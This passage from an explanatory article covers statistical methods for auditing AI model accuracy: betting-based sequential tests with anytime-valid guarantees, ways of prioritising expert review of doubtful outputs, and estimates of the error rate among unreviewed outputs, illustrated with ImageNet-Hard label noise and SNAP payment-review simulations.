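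*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by treating the audit as a series of bets. An auditor might test the claim that a model is at least 85% accurate on every kind of question that makes up at least 5% of its use. The auditor starts with one point.

1. Using the results so far, the auditor picks a group of questions on which the model might be weak, such as chemistry.
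2. An expert grades the model's answer to a random question from that group.
3. A wrong answer multiplies the auditor's points by 2.67, and a right answer multiplies them by 0.71.
4. If the total reaches 20 points, the auditor rejects the claim and stops.

These multipliers suit an auditor who suspects that accuracy is only 60%. They come from dividing the chance of each result at 60% accuracy by its chance at 85%, which gives 0.40/0.15 for a wrong answer and 0.60/0.85 for a right one. If the true accuracy is 85%, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is

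$$0.15 \times \frac{0.40}{0.15} + 0.85 \times \frac{0.60}{0.85} = 1.$$

If the model is at least 85% accurate on every group, the auditor cannot gain points on average, however they choose the groups. The chance of ever turning one point into 20 is then at most 5%, no matter how often the auditor looks at the results. Four wrong answers in the first six cases would give about 25 points, which is enough to stop. In simulations where the model was weak in chemistry, an auditor who knew where to look could finish in as few as 15 to 25 cases.

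A second series of bets determines whether a model passes. These are bets against the auditor's claim that it can find a weak group within a set number of cases, and they can start only once the auditor has used that many cases. Passing shows that this auditor's strategy failed to find a weakness, which means little if the strategy was poor. In the simulations, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed models that had a weakness.

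This kind of audit also can't estimate how many errors remain, because the auditor deliberately looks for hard cases. Zhou and colleagues note that such a sample provides no information about average performance.

### Where to spend experts' time

Experts can correct the most errors by examining the outputs that the checkers doubted, and they can prevent the most harm by also considering how serious a mistake would be. For example, a 2% chance of a wrong drug dose may deserve attention before a 40% chance of a misspelled name. But neither kind of review shows how many errors remain in the outputs nobody examined.

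Suppose experts review the 200 most doubtful of 1,000 outputs and correct 70 errors. If the 1,000 outputs originally had 100 errors, 30 remain among the other 800. If they had 300, then 230 remain. The experts would have seen the same 70 errors in both cases. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate among unreviewed outputs. If $\pi$ is the original error rate, $R$ the share of errors that the review covered and $b$ the share of outputs reviewed, that rate is

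$$\pi \times \frac{1-R}{1-b}.$$

With 100 original errors, this gives 0.10 × 0.30 / 0.80, or 3.75%. With 300, it gives about 29%. The experts can't determine $\pi$ or $R$ from the doubtful cases alone. But a random sample of 100 from the other 800 outputs would contain about four errors if there were 100 original errors and about 29 if there were 300, so the experts could easily tell the two possibilities apart.

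Applying the error rate of the doubtful cases to everything else would overestimate how many errors the checkers missed. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a collection of pictures that image-recognition models tend to get wrong, and estimated from human labels that 36% of its answer key was wrong or questionable. The rate for ordinary pictures is likely to be lower, because a model can appear to fail when the answer key is wrong, so a collection of apparent failures will tend to include more mislabeled pictures.

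Reviewing some unflagged cases also protects against a weak checker. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in SNAP, the US food-assistance program. When the AI detected fewer errors than in the study's main scenario, 17 jurisdictions reached the target by reviewing only flagged cases, compared with 25 when they also reviewed unflagged cases.

However, reviewing a random sample of 100 of the 800 unreviewed outputs would find only about one in eight of the remaining errors. Experts still need to set aside time for doubtful cases and those where an error would do serious harm.
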